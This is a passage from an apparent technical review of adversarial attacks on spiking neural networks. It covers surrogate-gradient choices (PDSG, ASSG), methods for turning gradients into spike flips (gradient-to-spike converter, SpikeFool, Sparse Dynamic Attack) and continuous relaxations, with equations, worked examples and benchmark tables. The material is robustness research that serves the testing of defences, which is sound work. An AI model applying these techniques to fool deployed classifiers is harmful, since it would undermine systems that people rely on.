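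Lun and colleagues start from a way of estimating a slope without a derivative, which Mukhoty, Bojkovic and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Efficient Training of SNN using Local Zeroth Order Method*, had used for training spiking neurons. The method draws a random number $z$, moves the potential up and down by $z\delta$, and compares the two outputs:

$$\hat g(u; z) = \frac{H(u + z\delta - \theta) - H(u - z\delta - \theta)}{2\delta}\, z$$

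If both potentials fall on the same side of the threshold, the outputs are equal and the estimate is 0. If the threshold lies between them, the estimate is $|z|/(2\delta)$. For example, with a potential of 0.7, a threshold of 1 and $\delta = 0.5$, a draw of $z = 0.4$ gives potentials of 0.9 and 0.5, so the estimate is 0. A draw of $z = 1$ gives 1.2 and 0.2, so the estimate is 1.

The surrogate is the average of this estimate over all draws. If $z$ follows a standard normal distribution with density $\varphi$, the average is

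$$\int_{|u-\theta|/\delta}^{\infty} \frac{z}{\delta}\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\delta}\exp\left(-\frac{(u-\theta)^2}{2\delta^2}\right).$$

This is a bell curve centred on the threshold, and $\delta$ sets its width. In the example its value is 0.67.

Lun and colleagues choose $\delta$ by arguing that an attack should not change firing rates much, because a defender could notice the change in power consumption. The potentials should then have about the same distribution after the attack as before. They assume this distribution is normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimate needs a $z$ with mean 0 and mean square 1, and $z$ meets these conditions if $\delta = \sigma$ and the neuron's potential is close to $\mu$. The surrogate is therefore as wide as the spread of the potentials. The attacker measures $\sigma$ during the forward pass, separately for each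 channel (the neurons that share one filter).

The last step shifts the curve to the right. Most potentials lie below the threshold, so a curve centred there gives most of the gradient to neurons that are not firing. The attack then tends to raise the firing rate and neglects neurons that it could silence. Lun and colleagues move the peak up by half a standard deviation:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{(u-\theta-0.5\sigma)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

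In the example, the slope at a potential of 0.7 falls from 0.67 to 0.44, and the slope at 1.3 rises from 0.67 to 0.79.

The size of the shift was chosen by experiment. Attack success rose as the shift grew, then fell when the shift became too large. If the potentials are normally distributed, the total gradient balances exactly around the threshold $\theta$ when the shift equals the distance from the mean $\mu$ to $\theta$. A shift of half a standard deviation therefore achieves this balance for neurons that fire at 31% of time steps. Neurons that fire at 16% would need a shift twice as large.

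### Are the potentials normal and near their mean?

There is some evidence that membrane potentials follow a normal distribution. *MPD-SGR* derives this distribution for networks with batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each layer, and finds that it closely fits the potentials measured in two layers of an 11-layer network. *A2SG* (Kang, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training, also models potentials as normal. It uses the central limit theorem, since a potential is a sum of many weighted inputs and such sums tend towards a normal distribution.

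However, the derivation in *MPD-SGR* makes simplifications that do not match the networks of Lun and colleagues. It treats the inputs at different time steps as independent, although direct encoding repeats the same picture at every step. It also assumes that a spike subtracts a fixed amount from the potential, and replaces the individual spikes with their average. With a hard reset, neurons that have just fired restart from zero, while the others carry over their below-threshold potentials. The distribution of potentials is therefore a mixture of two groups, which may or may not look roughly normal.

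The assumption that potentials are near their mean is harder to defend. Firing rates in SNNs are usually far below 50%, so the threshold, where an attacker needs a good slope, is well above the mean. Lun and colleagues acknowledge this when they introduce the shift, and Kang and colleagues even assume that the mean lies below the whole surrogate window. If the mean is one standard deviation below the threshold, then for a neuron at the threshold, $z$ has a mean of −1 and a mean square of 2, but the estimate requires 0 and 1.

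Mukhoty and colleagues also note that the known properties of the two-point estimate apply only to continuous functions, so they do not cover the firing function, which is discontinuous.

A simpler justification for the bell curve avoids these problems. If normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to a neuron's potential, the neuron's probability of firing changes smoothly with the potential, and the derivative of that probability is exactly the unshifted PDSG formula. This holds wherever the mean of the potentials lies, but it does not explain why the noise should be as large as their spread. The case for that width, and for the shift, depends on how well the attack works.

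Kang and colleagues use a similarly asymmetric surrogate for a different reason. It is a sloping line that gives larger gradients to neurons with higher potentials. They use it to make gradients vary less across neurons, which helps training.

### Results on images

The next table shows results on smaller images, in percent, for PDSG, the fitted surrogate that succeeded on every ImageNet image under PGD. The STBP columns use the training surrogate, and all networks use direct encoding unless noted.

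| Victim | FGSM, 8/255: STBP | FGSM, 8/255: HART | FGSM, 8/255: PDSG | PGD, 2/255: STBP | PGD, 2/255: HART | PGD, 2/255: PDSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 52.36 | 46.72 | 79.56 | 66.74 | 66.77 | 69.62 |
| the same, trained on adversarial examples | 22.31 | 47.18 | 47.42 | 4.21 | 9.95 | 10.68 |
| the same, Poisson encoding | 28.92 | 31.57 | 32.59 | 8.39 | 8.50 | 8.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 11 layers | 45.37 | 38.89 | 82.71 | 41.07 | 48.12 | 39.20 |
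| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 71.50 | 70.32 | 83.29 | 81.92 | 86.95 | 78.50 |

PDSG does best in single-step attacks with the larger budget, where it beats the training surrogate by 27 percentage points on the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network. An ordinary arctangent beats the training surrogate by 16 points, so more than half of PDSG's gain doesn't depend on information about the network's potentials.

With the smaller budget, PDSG does worse than STBP and HART on the last two networks in the table. It also does worse on ImageNet, where it succeeds on 87.43% of images, compared with 90.01% for STBP and 91.41% for HART. A surrogate as wide as the spread of the potentials may guide the attack poorly when the attacker can change each potential only slightly.

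The training surrogate is a particularly bad choice against a network trained on adversarial examples. With a budget of 8/255, PGD succeeded on 28.23% of images with the training surrogate and 62.16% with PDSG. But even PDSG missed many adversarial examples at 2/255. With that budget, PGD with PDSG succeeded on 10.68% of images, while Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients, succeeded on 44.79%.

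Lun and colleagues also varied the leak. In a network without leak, a single-step attack at 8/255 succeeded on 77.98% of images with PDSG and 40.57% with the training surrogate. The two surrogates did about equally well on event data in integer grids. PDSG takes longer because the attacker has to compute the standard deviations. With a batch size of one, PGD took 3.22 seconds per image with PDSG, about 50% longer than with STBP.

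### A different sharpness for every neuron

PDSG uses one width for a whole channel. Wang and colleagues object that PDSG computes this width from a batch of inputs, so it cannot adapt to a single image. In their tests with many more iterations, PDSG often did worse than the surrogate used in training. They propose the Adaptive Sharpness Surrogate Gradient (ASSG), which sets the width separately for each neuron, time step and input, and updates it as the attack proceeds.

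ASSG limits a neuron's gradient-vanishing degree, which is the share of the surrogate's area within the neuron's distance $x$ from the threshold. A sharpness parameter $\alpha$ controls the surrogate's width. If the vanishing degree is $G(x)$ at $\alpha = 1$, it is $G(\alpha x)$ in general. For example, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 makes the surrogate twice as tall and half as wide, and the vanishing degree becomes $G(2x)$.

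Wang and colleagues want the sharpest surrogate that keeps a neuron's average vanishing degree at or below a chosen bound $A$. They derive it as follows:

1. The surrogate is symmetric and never rises as the distance from the threshold grows. Each further step outwards therefore adds no more area than the one before, so $G$ is concave: its graph rises ever less steeply.
2. For a concave function, Jensen's inequality states that the average of the function's values is at most its value at the average. If the neuron's distance from the threshold varies during the attack, then
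$$\mathbb{E}[G(\alpha x)] \le G(\alpha\, \mathbb{E}[x]).$$
3. The average vanishing degree therefore stays within the bound if $G(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[x]) = A$. Let $\omega$ be the number for which $G(\omega) = A$. The sharpness is then
$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\mathbb{E}[x]}.$$

A neuron that stays close to the threshold gets a sharp surrogate, and one that stays far away gets a flat one.

For the arctangent surrogate, the formulas are

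$$g(x) = \frac{2\alpha}{4 + \pi^2\alpha^2x^2}, \qquad G(\alpha x) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right).$$

A bound of 0.87 gives

$$\omega = \frac{2}{\pi}\tan\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\times 0.87\right) \approx 0.637 \times 4.83 \approx 3.07.$$

Suppose a neuron is 0.2 from the threshold in half of the iterations and 0.6 in the other half. Its average distance is 0.4, so its sharpness is 3.07/0.4, or about 7.7. Its vanishing degree is 0.75 at the shorter distance and 0.91 at the longer one. Its average vanishing degree is 0.83, within the bound of 0.87.

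At its average distance from the threshold, a neuron has a slope of about 0.063 divided by that distance. The slope is 0.63 for a neuron that is typically 0.1 from the threshold and 0.063 for one that is typically 1 away. The more distant neuron still passes a gradient, but it influences the result less.

For a rectangle, $\omega$ equals the bound. With a bound of 0.87, the rectangle extends to 1.15 times the neuron's average distance from the threshold on either side. If the neuron is further away than this at a time step, it passes no gradient at that step. An arctangent would avoid this.

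### Updating the sharpness during an attack

An attacker does not know in advance how far each neuron will be from the threshold on average. ASSG estimates this with a running average. In each iteration $k$, the attacker does the following:

1. Run the network on the current input and record the distance $x_k$ from the threshold for every neuron and time step.
2. Update the running average, $M_k = 0.9\,M_{k-1} + 0.1\,x_k$.
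3. Update a running average of how much the distance varies, $D_k = 0.9\,D_{k-1} + 0.1\,|x_k - M_k|$.
4. Set the sharpness to $\alpha = \omega/(M_k + 1.5\,D_k)$.
5. Run the backward pass with these surrogates and update the input.

The term with $D_k$ widens the surrogate for neurons whose potentials vary a lot. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, including this term raised the attack's success rate from 86.33% to 88.44%. Wang and colleagues found that weighting it more heavily raised the rate further, up to 89.30% with a weight of 3.5, but they do not know why.

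The running average starts at 1 for every neuron, so ASSG takes time to adapt. If a neuron is always 0.2 from the threshold, its average is still 0.92 after one iteration and 0.48 after ten, and it reaches 0.20 after about fifty. In a single-step attack, ASSG would give nearly every neuron a similar, wide surrogate. This may be why ASSG increased the loss more slowly than STBP and HART at first, then overtook them.

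Wang and colleagues checked that the method controls vanishing as intended. With a bound of 0.87, the distribution of vanishing degrees across the network had a narrow peak at 0.8669. With a fixed sharpness, the values were much more spread out. After 75 iterations, the sharpness patterns for different images were almost uncorrelated, so the surrogates adapted to individual inputs.

### Adaptive against fixed sharpness

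To test whether this adaptation helps, Wang and colleagues compared ASSG with the best fixed sharpness they could find for each surrogate shape. They attacked 19-layer networks trained on adversarial examples, using a PGD variant with automatic step sizes and perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Shape | CIFAR-10, best fixed | CIFAR-10, ASSG | CIFAR-100, best fixed | CIFAR-100, ASSG |
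|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 84.04 | 88.44 | 91.40 | 93.19 |
| Rectangle | 77.90 | 86.82 | 90.02 | 92.31 |
| Triangle | 81.07 | 89.53 | 91.08 | 93.41 |
| Sigmoid derivative | 81.89 | 89.30 | 91.22 | 93.35 |
| Gaussian | 81.29 | 89.46 | 91.16 | 93.42 |

ASSG outperforms a fixed surrogate with every shape. It also makes the choice of shape less important. On CIFAR-10, it reduces the gap between the best and worst shapes from 6.1 points to 2.7. The arctangent is the best fixed surrogate, probably because its long tails give some gradient even to neurons far from the firing threshold. Once ASSG gives each neuron its own width, the arctangent loses this advantage and does slightly worse than three of the other shapes.

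Wang and colleagues tuned both sides of the comparison, searching for the best fixed sharpness and the best bound $A$, so it is fair in that respect. They report that attack success is not very sensitive to $A$.

On CIFAR-10, an attacker could get about two-thirds of ASSG's improvement over the training surrogate by switching to a better fixed surrogate. Attacks using the training surrogate, a triangle, succeeded on 75.11% of the images. The best fixed arctangent added 8.9 percentage points, and ASSG with an arctangent added another 4.4.

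ASSG needs more time and memory because it stores running averages for every neuron, time step and input. For 100 attack steps on a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues report these costs:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| STBP | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| PDSG | 13.7 | 11.3 |
| ASSG | 15.4 | 13.6 |

ASSG takes 36% more time and 43% more memory than STBP. This overhead is modest for an evaluation, but it would add up in adversarial training, which runs an attack on every batch.

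### Vanishing is only half of the problem

The vanishing degree measures whether a neuron passes a gradient but not whether the gradient is right. An almost flat surrogate has a vanishing degree near 0 and can still point the attack in the wrong direction, as the wide rectangle did in the eleven-neuron example. The theory behind ASSG therefore cannot determine the best bound. Wang and colleagues found it by trying values from 0.82 to 0.90 and keeping the one with the highest success rate.

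An attacker needs to know whether a permitted change to the input will push a potential across the threshold. That depends on how far the change can move the potential, which neither PDSG nor ASSG measures. PDSG uses the spread of the potentials, and ASSG uses their distance from the threshold. Both methods treat a sharper surrogate as more accurate because its integral is closer to the step function, but the sharpest possible surrogate is the true derivative, which gives the attacker no useful gradient.

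The bound also applies to one neuron at a time, but the input gradient combines slopes from many layers. Small errors in those slopes can add up and give a pixel's gradient the wrong sign.

A more direct check would compare the surrogate's gradient with the actual change in loss when the attacker changes the input slightly. Dspike, a training method from 2021, similarly adjusts the surrogate's shape until its gradient points in nearly the same direction as one measured by making small changes. According to Kang and colleagues, the amount of computation Dspike needs limits its use on large networks.

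## Turning continuous gradients into spike flips

Even with a perfect surrogate, an attacker must decide which entries of a binary event grid to flip. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, gradient attacks on spike inputs differ mainly in how they convert the continuous input gradient into spike changes. *Time Is All It Takes* sums up the common pattern as "score, select, project", which means ranking the entries, choosing some within the budget, and flipping them.

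### The format problem and the size problem

The format problem arises because image attacks add a small amount to each element. Adding 0.03 to an entry of 0 gives 0.03, which is not valid in a binary grid. Rounding makes the entry valid but turns it back into 0. The attacker then computes the same gradient for the same input, and rounding removes the change again.

*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) studies attacks that make a network use more energy. According to the paper, one reason an earlier attack on images does not carry over to event data is that thresholding the attack's continuous changes back to 0s and 1s would destroy the gradient signal it needs.

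Even when every change is a valid flip, the gradient can give a poor estimate of the flip's effect. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a flip changes an entry by a full unit, about 32 times the usual image budget of 8/255. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1, an incoming spike has a weight of 0.5, and the surrogate slope is 0.5. The surrogate then predicts that one extra input spike will add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 output spikes, whether the neuron's potential is 0.4 or 0.6. The actual effect is no output spike at 0.4, because the potential only reaches 0.9, and one output spike at 0.6, because it reaches 1.1.

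| Potential before | Predicted change in output spikes | Potential after the extra input spike | True change in output spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 1 |

The extra spike makes the neuron fire only if its potential is already at least 0.5, one input weight below the threshold. With a weight of 0.7, both neurons would fire.

Flips also interact. Two extra spikes would raise the first neuron's potential from 0.4 to 1.4 and make it fire, although neither spike alone would make it fire. A gradient-based estimate adds up the effects of different flips as if they were independent.

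### The gradient-to-spike converter

Liang and colleagues solve the format problem with a gradient-to-spike converter. It starts from a gradient that points in the direction the attacker wants to move the input. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every gradient entry and rescale the results to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a random mask that selects each entry with a probability equal to its rescaled gradient.
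3. Replace the selected gradients by their signs, +1 or −1, and set all others to 0.
4. Cancel every change that would produce an invalid input, which means a −1 where the input is 0 or a +1 where it is 1.
5. Add the remaining changes to the input.

Here is one possible draw for an input with five elements, where rescaling divides each gradient by the largest absolute value:

| Element | Input | Gradient | Probability of selection | Selected? | Sign | After cancelling | New input |
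|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | yes | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.75 | yes | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.50 | yes | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The converter flips the first two elements. Lowering the third would help the attack, but it is already 0, so the converter cancels that change. The fifth could flip, but its gradient is so small that the mask selects it only once in 20 draws.

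The purpose of sampling is to keep the perturbation small, since taking signs and cancelling invalid changes would be enough to keep the input binary. On N-MNIST, a gradient had up to about 1,000 non-zero entries, and sampling removed more than 96% of them, leaving at most about 40 candidates per iteration. For so few to survive, the average rescaled gradient must be below 0.04, so a few entries must have much larger gradients than the rest. If all the gradients were about the same size, sampling would remove hardly any.

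Liang and colleagues tested the converter with and without sampling, leaving out the random flips they use when the gradient is zero. Sampling made the perturbation smaller in every case and raised the attack success rate on most datasets, especially for targeted attacks. They attribute the higher success rate to better convergence with smaller perturbations. This makes sense because each gradient entry describes the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, which becomes much less accurate when hundreds of entries are flipped at once.

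Liang and colleagues use BIM instead of the single-step FGSM because, with binary inputs, finding the right entries to change matters more than choosing the size of the change, and BIM can select new entries in each iteration.

The converter does not address the size problem. In the two-neuron example, it would give both input spikes the same chance of being selected, although only one has any effect. It also never checks whether an individual flip helped, so useless flips can stay in the final input.

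### SpikeFool

*Adversarial attacks on spiking convolutional neural networks for event-based vision* (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2022) presents SpikeFool, an attack designed to flip fewer entries. It adapts SparseFool, an attack on ANNs that changes only a few pixels. SpikeFool computes a continuous perturbation concentrated on a few entries, then rounds it.

SparseFool relies on an older attack called DeepFool to find the boundary between two classes. Let $h(x)$ be the gap between the network's output for the correct class and its output for a competing class. The prediction changes when this gap falls below zero. If the network were linear, the shortest step to the boundary would be

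$$r = -\frac{h(x)}{\|\nabla h(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla h(x).$$

Real boundaries are curved, so DeepFool recomputes the gradient and repeats the step until the prediction changes. The resulting perturbation usually spreads over many entries, so SparseFool uses it only to estimate the boundary's location and direction. SparseFool then changes the entry with the most influence on the gap until the input reaches the estimated boundary or the entry reaches its limit. If the entry reaches its limit first, SparseFool moves on to the next most influential entry.

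SpikeFool sets the limits to 0 and 1 and rounds the perturbed input to whole numbers after each iteration. This solves the format problem, but rounding can make the attack stall. Suppose a linear network receives the input 0, 0, 1, the gap is 1, and the gradient of the gap is −0.8, −0.6, 0.2. DeepFool's step would change all three entries, by about 0.77, 0.58 and −0.19. SparseFool instead raises the first entry to its limit of 1, which reduces the gap to 0.2. Reaching the boundary then requires raising the second entry by a third, but rounding returns that entry to 0, and the same thing happens in the next iteration.

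SpikeFool's parameter $\lambda$ makes the attack aim beyond the estimated boundary. With $\lambda = 2$, the attack in this example tries to lower the gap by 2 instead of 1. It flips all three entries and brings the gap to −0.6. Flipping just the first two would have brought it to −0.4, which would have been enough. A larger $\lambda$ therefore makes success more likely but adds flips.

DeepFool's steps also shrink as the input approaches the decision boundary, until they no longer push any neuron's potential across its threshold and the output stops changing. Büchel and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum step size, $\eta$. Without it, the attack succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST recordings. With a minimum of 0.2, the success rate was 99.53% in the main experiment.

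They compared SpikeFool with their own implementation of the attack by Liang and colleagues on 1,000 recordings from each of two datasets. One of them, DVS-Gesture, contains event-camera recordings of 11 types of hand and arm gestures.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate (%) | Median entries flipped | Median seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | gradient-to-spike converter | 100.00 | 865 | 0.69 |
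| N-MNIST | SpikeFool, $\lambda = 2$ | 99.53 | 256 | 24.87 |
| DVS-Gesture | gradient-to-spike converter | 99.77 | 1,346 | 0.53 |
| DVS-Gesture | SpikeFool, $\lambda = 1$ | 97.61 | 116 | 2.85 |
| DVS-Gesture | SpikeFool, $\lambda = 3$ | 100.00 | 311 | 2.56 |

SpikeFool flips far fewer entries, but on N-MNIST it takes 36 times as long.

In the supplement to a 2021 preprint of the paper, Büchel and colleagues also tested a version of PGD that accumulates small updates in a continuous copy of the input, so that rounding does not erase them. It succeeded on 48.63% of N-MNIST recordings and typically queried the network more than 1,000 times, while SpikeFool needed 26 to 45 queries. A variant treats each entry as a random draw and updates its probability with Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation of random sampling. It succeeded every time but flipped a median of 839 entries.

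SpikeFool mostly adds spikes. On N-MNIST, it added an average of 214 spikes per recording and removed 7.6, with most additions near the start. Büchel and colleagues attribute this timing to the lack of leak in their neurons. Without leak, a neuron keeps the charge from an early spike until it fires, so the spike has more time to affect the output.

Büchel and colleagues also ran 777 attacked gesture recordings on a neuromorphic chip. The attacks succeeded on 93.28% of them in simulation and 88.05% on the chip. The chip stores weights less precisely than the simulation and can drop events when too many arrive at once. The researchers left out the few spike removals to simplify the conversion back to a stream of events. The attack therefore does not depend on reproducing every flip exactly.

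### The Sparse Dynamic Attack

SpikeFool still relies on the gradient to predict what a whole flip will do. The Sparse Dynamic Attack (SDA), from *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, uses the gradient only to choose candidate flips, then tests them on the network before making them.

The loss is the gap between the correct class's output and the highest other output, so the attacker wants to lower it. For an entry $x_i$, the only possible change is $\Delta_i = 1 - 2x_i$, which is +1 if the entry is 0 and −1 if it is 1. The attack repeats these steps:

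1. Compute the input gradient, preferably with PDSG, the surrogate fitted to the network's potentials.
2. Keep the entries where the gradient predicts that the possible flip will lower the loss. These are 0s with a negative gradient and 1s with a positive one. Leave out entries that the attack has already flipped.
3. Take the $k$ entries with the largest gradients. The number $k$ is 10 in the first round, 20 in the second, 30 in the third, and so on.
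4. Run the network once for each of these candidates, with only that entry flipped, and compute the finite difference
$$FD_i = \frac{L(x + \Delta_i e_i) - L(x)}{\Delta_i},$$
where $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere.
5. Flip all the candidates whose test did not raise the loss. Stop if the network now misclassifies the input.

The second step uses the converter's sign rule but applies it before selecting entries, so invalid changes do not take up places on the list.

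The fourth step addresses the size problem. In the two-neuron example, the gradient ranks both input spikes equally, but the test shows that one adds an output spike and the other does nothing. The attack accepts flips that lower the loss or leave it unchanged. If it rejected every flip that had no effect alone, it could never find a pair of spikes that make a neuron fire only when combined.

Accepting these flips also lets useless ones through, so after a successful attack a second stage removes some of them. It sorts the flips by the absolute value of their finite differences, then uses binary search to look for the largest group of the weakest flips that it can undo without restoring the correct prediction. It first undoes about half of the flips, then tries more if the attack still works or fewer if it doesn't. With 500 flips, this takes about nine forward passes, while testing every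 possible cut-off could take 500.

The binary search assumes that if undoing a certain number of flips makes the attack fail, undoing more will not make it succeed again. This may not hold when flips interact. The ranking can also be out of date, because the attack measures each flip before adding the others from the same round and later rounds. The search checks each version it keeps, so the reduced input still fools the network, but a smaller set of flips that also does so may exist.

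### The cost of testing each flip

After $N$ rounds, the attack has tested

$$10 + 20 + \dots + 10N = 5N(N+1)$$

candidate flips. On CIFAR10-DVS, successful attacks took an average of 12.33 rounds. A 12-round attack needs 780 forward passes for the tests, as well as 12 gradient computations. Testing every possible flip just once would take 327,680 forward passes, because the recordings have two channels, 128 by 128 pixels and ten time steps.

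The candidates in a round do not depend on each other, so the attacker can test them in parallel. But the computation required rises quickly if the attack does not succeed early. An attack that ran for the full 500 rounds would test about 1.25 million flips, nearly four times as many as a single pass over the whole recording.

On N-MNIST, Lun and colleagues found that SDA took 7.48 seconds per input with the surrogate from training and 0.95 seconds with PDSG, which reduced the number of rounds. The converter took about 0.25 seconds with either surrogate, and SpikeFool took at least 12.44 seconds.

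They also varied how many candidates the attack tests per round on CIFAR10-DVS. The flip counts and rounds in the table include only successful attacks.

| Candidates per round | Success rate (%) | Median entries flipped | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 10 | 12 | 12.5 | 3.17 |
| always 100 | 100 | 309.5 | 9.97 |
| 1, 2, 3, … | 99 | 280 | 56.11 |
| 10, 20, 30, … | 100 | 303 | 12.33 |
| 50, 100, 150, … | 100 | 341 | 5.64 |

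Testing only ten candidates per round usually fails. Lun and colleagues explain that the gradient is a coarse estimate, so a short list can miss important entries. The attack also gets stuck if all ten candidates raise the loss, because it flips nothing and the next round produces the same gradient and the same ten candidates. A growing list avoids this by adding new candidates. The low median of 12.5 flips covers only the 12 recordings that were easiest to attack.

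### How many flips each attack needs

Lun and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 correctly classified recordings from each of three datasets. They set no limit on the number of flips and used PDSG with SDA. The table gives the median number of entries flipped in successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

| Dataset | Entries per recording | Gradient-to-spike converter | SpikeFool | SDA |
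|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 23,120 | 1,162 (91%) | 356 (97%) | 171 (100%) |
| DVS-Gesture | 327,680 | 7,587 (100%) | 1,908 (69%) | 770 (100%) |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 327,680 | 2,191 (100%) | 491 (100%) | 303 (100%) |

SDA needs the fewest flips on all three datasets. The DVS-Gesture medians understate its advantage over SpikeFool, because SpikeFool's median leaves out the 31 recordings where it failed.

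On CIFAR10-DVS, SDA with PDSG succeeded on 82% of recordings within a budget of 800 flips, or 0.24% of the entries. SpikeFool with the training surrogate succeeded on 70% and the converter on 4%. With only 100 recordings, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 73% to 88% for SDA and 60% to 78% for SpikeFool. The converter is clearly far behind, but SDA's lead over SpikeFool at this budget is less certain.

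The choice of surrogate also affects how the attacks compare. On CIFAR10-DVS, SDA with the training surrogate succeeded on 78% of recordings within 800 flips, and PDSG raised that by only four percentage points. PDSG lowered SpikeFool's success rate from 70% to 8%. On N-MNIST, SDA and SpikeFool both succeeded on 93% of recordings within 800 flips when they used the training surrogate. PDSG raised SDA's rate to 99%, and from 23% to 63% when the budget was 200 flips.

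Flip counts from different papers are harder to compare because the number of time steps and the victim networks differ. Büchel and colleagues divided each N-MNIST recording into 60 time steps, while Lun and colleagues used ten. SpikeFool flipped a median of 256 entries (0.18% of the total) in the first case and 356 (1.5%) in the second.

### Which parts of the attack help

Lun and colleagues tested what each part of SDA contributes by starting with a simple version that flips the entries with the largest gradients, then adding the other parts one at a time. They measured success rates on CIFAR10-DVS with a budget of 800 flips.

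| Version | Success rate (%) | Median entries flipped |
|---|---|---|
| largest gradients only | 69 | 450 |
| + loss based on the gap between outputs | 72 | 450 |
| + testing each flip | 75 | 389.5 |
| + removing needless flips | 78 | 351.5 |
| + PDSG | 82 | 303 |

The simple version flips a median of 450 entries, compared with 2,191 for the converter. Most of SDA's advantage over the converter therefore comes from flipping a short list of entries with the largest gradients instead of a random sample. Testing each flip reduces the median by 13%, and removing needless flips reduces it by a further 10%. Each addition raised the success rate by only three or four recordings out of 100, so each of these gains could be due to chance.

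### Leak and the number of time steps

The number of flips also depends on the victim network. Lun and colleagues trained networks with different leak factors on CIFAR10-DVS, and both attacks succeeded on all 100 recordings each time:

| Leak factor | Median flips, SpikeFool | Median flips, SDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 896.5 | 402 |
| 0.5 | 491 | 303 |
| 0.75 | 271 | 152.5 |
| 1.0 (no leak) | 253 | 105.5 |

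Lun and colleagues suggest that networks with more leak may be more robust. Büchel and colleagues' explanation for early spikes would account for this, since an added spike has a shorter effect when more of its charge leaks away.

More time steps also make the attack harder. With a leak factor of 0.5, SDA's median was 86.5 flips for a network with five time steps and 303 for one with ten. With 20 steps, the median rose to 2,570 and the attack succeeded on only 89% of recordings. Doubling the time steps only doubles the number of input entries, so the larger input does not fully explain the increase.

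An attacker can also move spikes instead of adding or removing them. *Time Is All It Takes* reports that its retiming attack is competitive with SpikeFool and SDA when all three may alter the same number of spikes, and often stronger on N-MNIST and DVS-Gesture. However, moving a spike changes two entries in the grid, the one it leaves and the one it enters, so a budget of 200 moves allows up to 400 changed entries.

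## Optimizing a continuous stand-in for the spike input

The gradient-to-spike converter and its successors compute a gradient for a binary input and then decide which entries to flip. An attacker can instead optimize continuous variables that a fixed rule converts into a valid spike input. Small gradient steps accumulate in these variables until they change a spike. Carrying the gradient back through the rule is difficult because the rule usually contains a cut-off or a random draw and has no useful derivative.

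### The straight-through estimator

The simplest rule gives each input entry its own variable $a$ between 0 and 1, and sets the entry to 1 (a spike) if $a$ is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. Raptis and Stratigopoulos use a cutoff of 0.5 in their attacks. Like the firing function, this step function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

The straight-through estimator applies the cut in the forward pass and ignores it in the backward pass, where it treats the entry $x$ as if it were equal to $a$:

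$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss, the gradient for an entry is 0.8, and the step size is 0.1. Rounding after every step would erase each change of 0.08, but the continuous variable accumulates them, going from 0 to 0.08, then 0.16, and passing the 0.5 threshold at the seventh step with 0.56. With a gradient of 0.08, it would take 63 steps. Entries with large, steady gradients therefore flip first. If the new spike lowers the loss, the next gradient may change sign and push the variable back below the threshold.

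The estimator solves the format problem but not the size problem, because the attack still uses the gradient to decide on a whole spike.

### The Gumbel-Softmax

A second kind of rule draws the spike at random and lets the variables control the probabilities. Each option $j$ (here "spike" or "no spike") has a score $\alpha_j$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One way to draw an option with exactly these probabilities is to add independent noise $g_j$ from a Gumbel distribution to each score and pick the highest total. The variables are now separate from the randomness, but picking the highest total still has no useful derivative. The Gumbel-Softmax replaces that step with another softmax:

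$$\hat p_j = \frac{\exp\bigl((\alpha_j + g_j)/\kappa\bigr)}{\sum_l \exp\bigl((\alpha_l + g_l)/\kappa\bigr)}$$

The temperature $\kappa$ sets how close the result is to choosing a single option. When $\kappa$ is low, one option gets nearly all the weight, and as $\kappa$ rises, the weights become nearly equal.

For an entry with two options, only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose "spike" scores 0.5 less than "no spike", so its probability is 0.38. In one draw, the noise favours "spike" by 1.5, which puts it ahead by 1.0. The soft value of the entry and its slope with respect to the score difference depend on the temperature:

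| Temperature | Soft value of the entry | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

A low temperature gives almost valid inputs but hardly any gradient, while a high temperature gives inputs that look nothing like spikes. Choosing the width of a surrogate involves a similar trade-off.

An attacker can avoid feeding soft values to the network by using a straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the sampled spike, and the backward pass uses the slope of the soft value. With a slope of 0.20 at a temperature of 1, an input gradient of 0.8 becomes a gradient of 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 for the score difference. A step size of 2 then moves the difference from −0.5 to about −0.19, which raises the probability of a spike from 0.38 to 0.45.

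The same variables can be optimized for other goals. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* optimizes one variable for every entry of a spike recording, using a loss that falls as neurons fire more often.

### Gradients through Poisson encoding

Poisson encoding generates spikes from an image's pixel values, which are already continuous, and Bu and colleagues use a straight-through estimator to pass the gradient back to those values.

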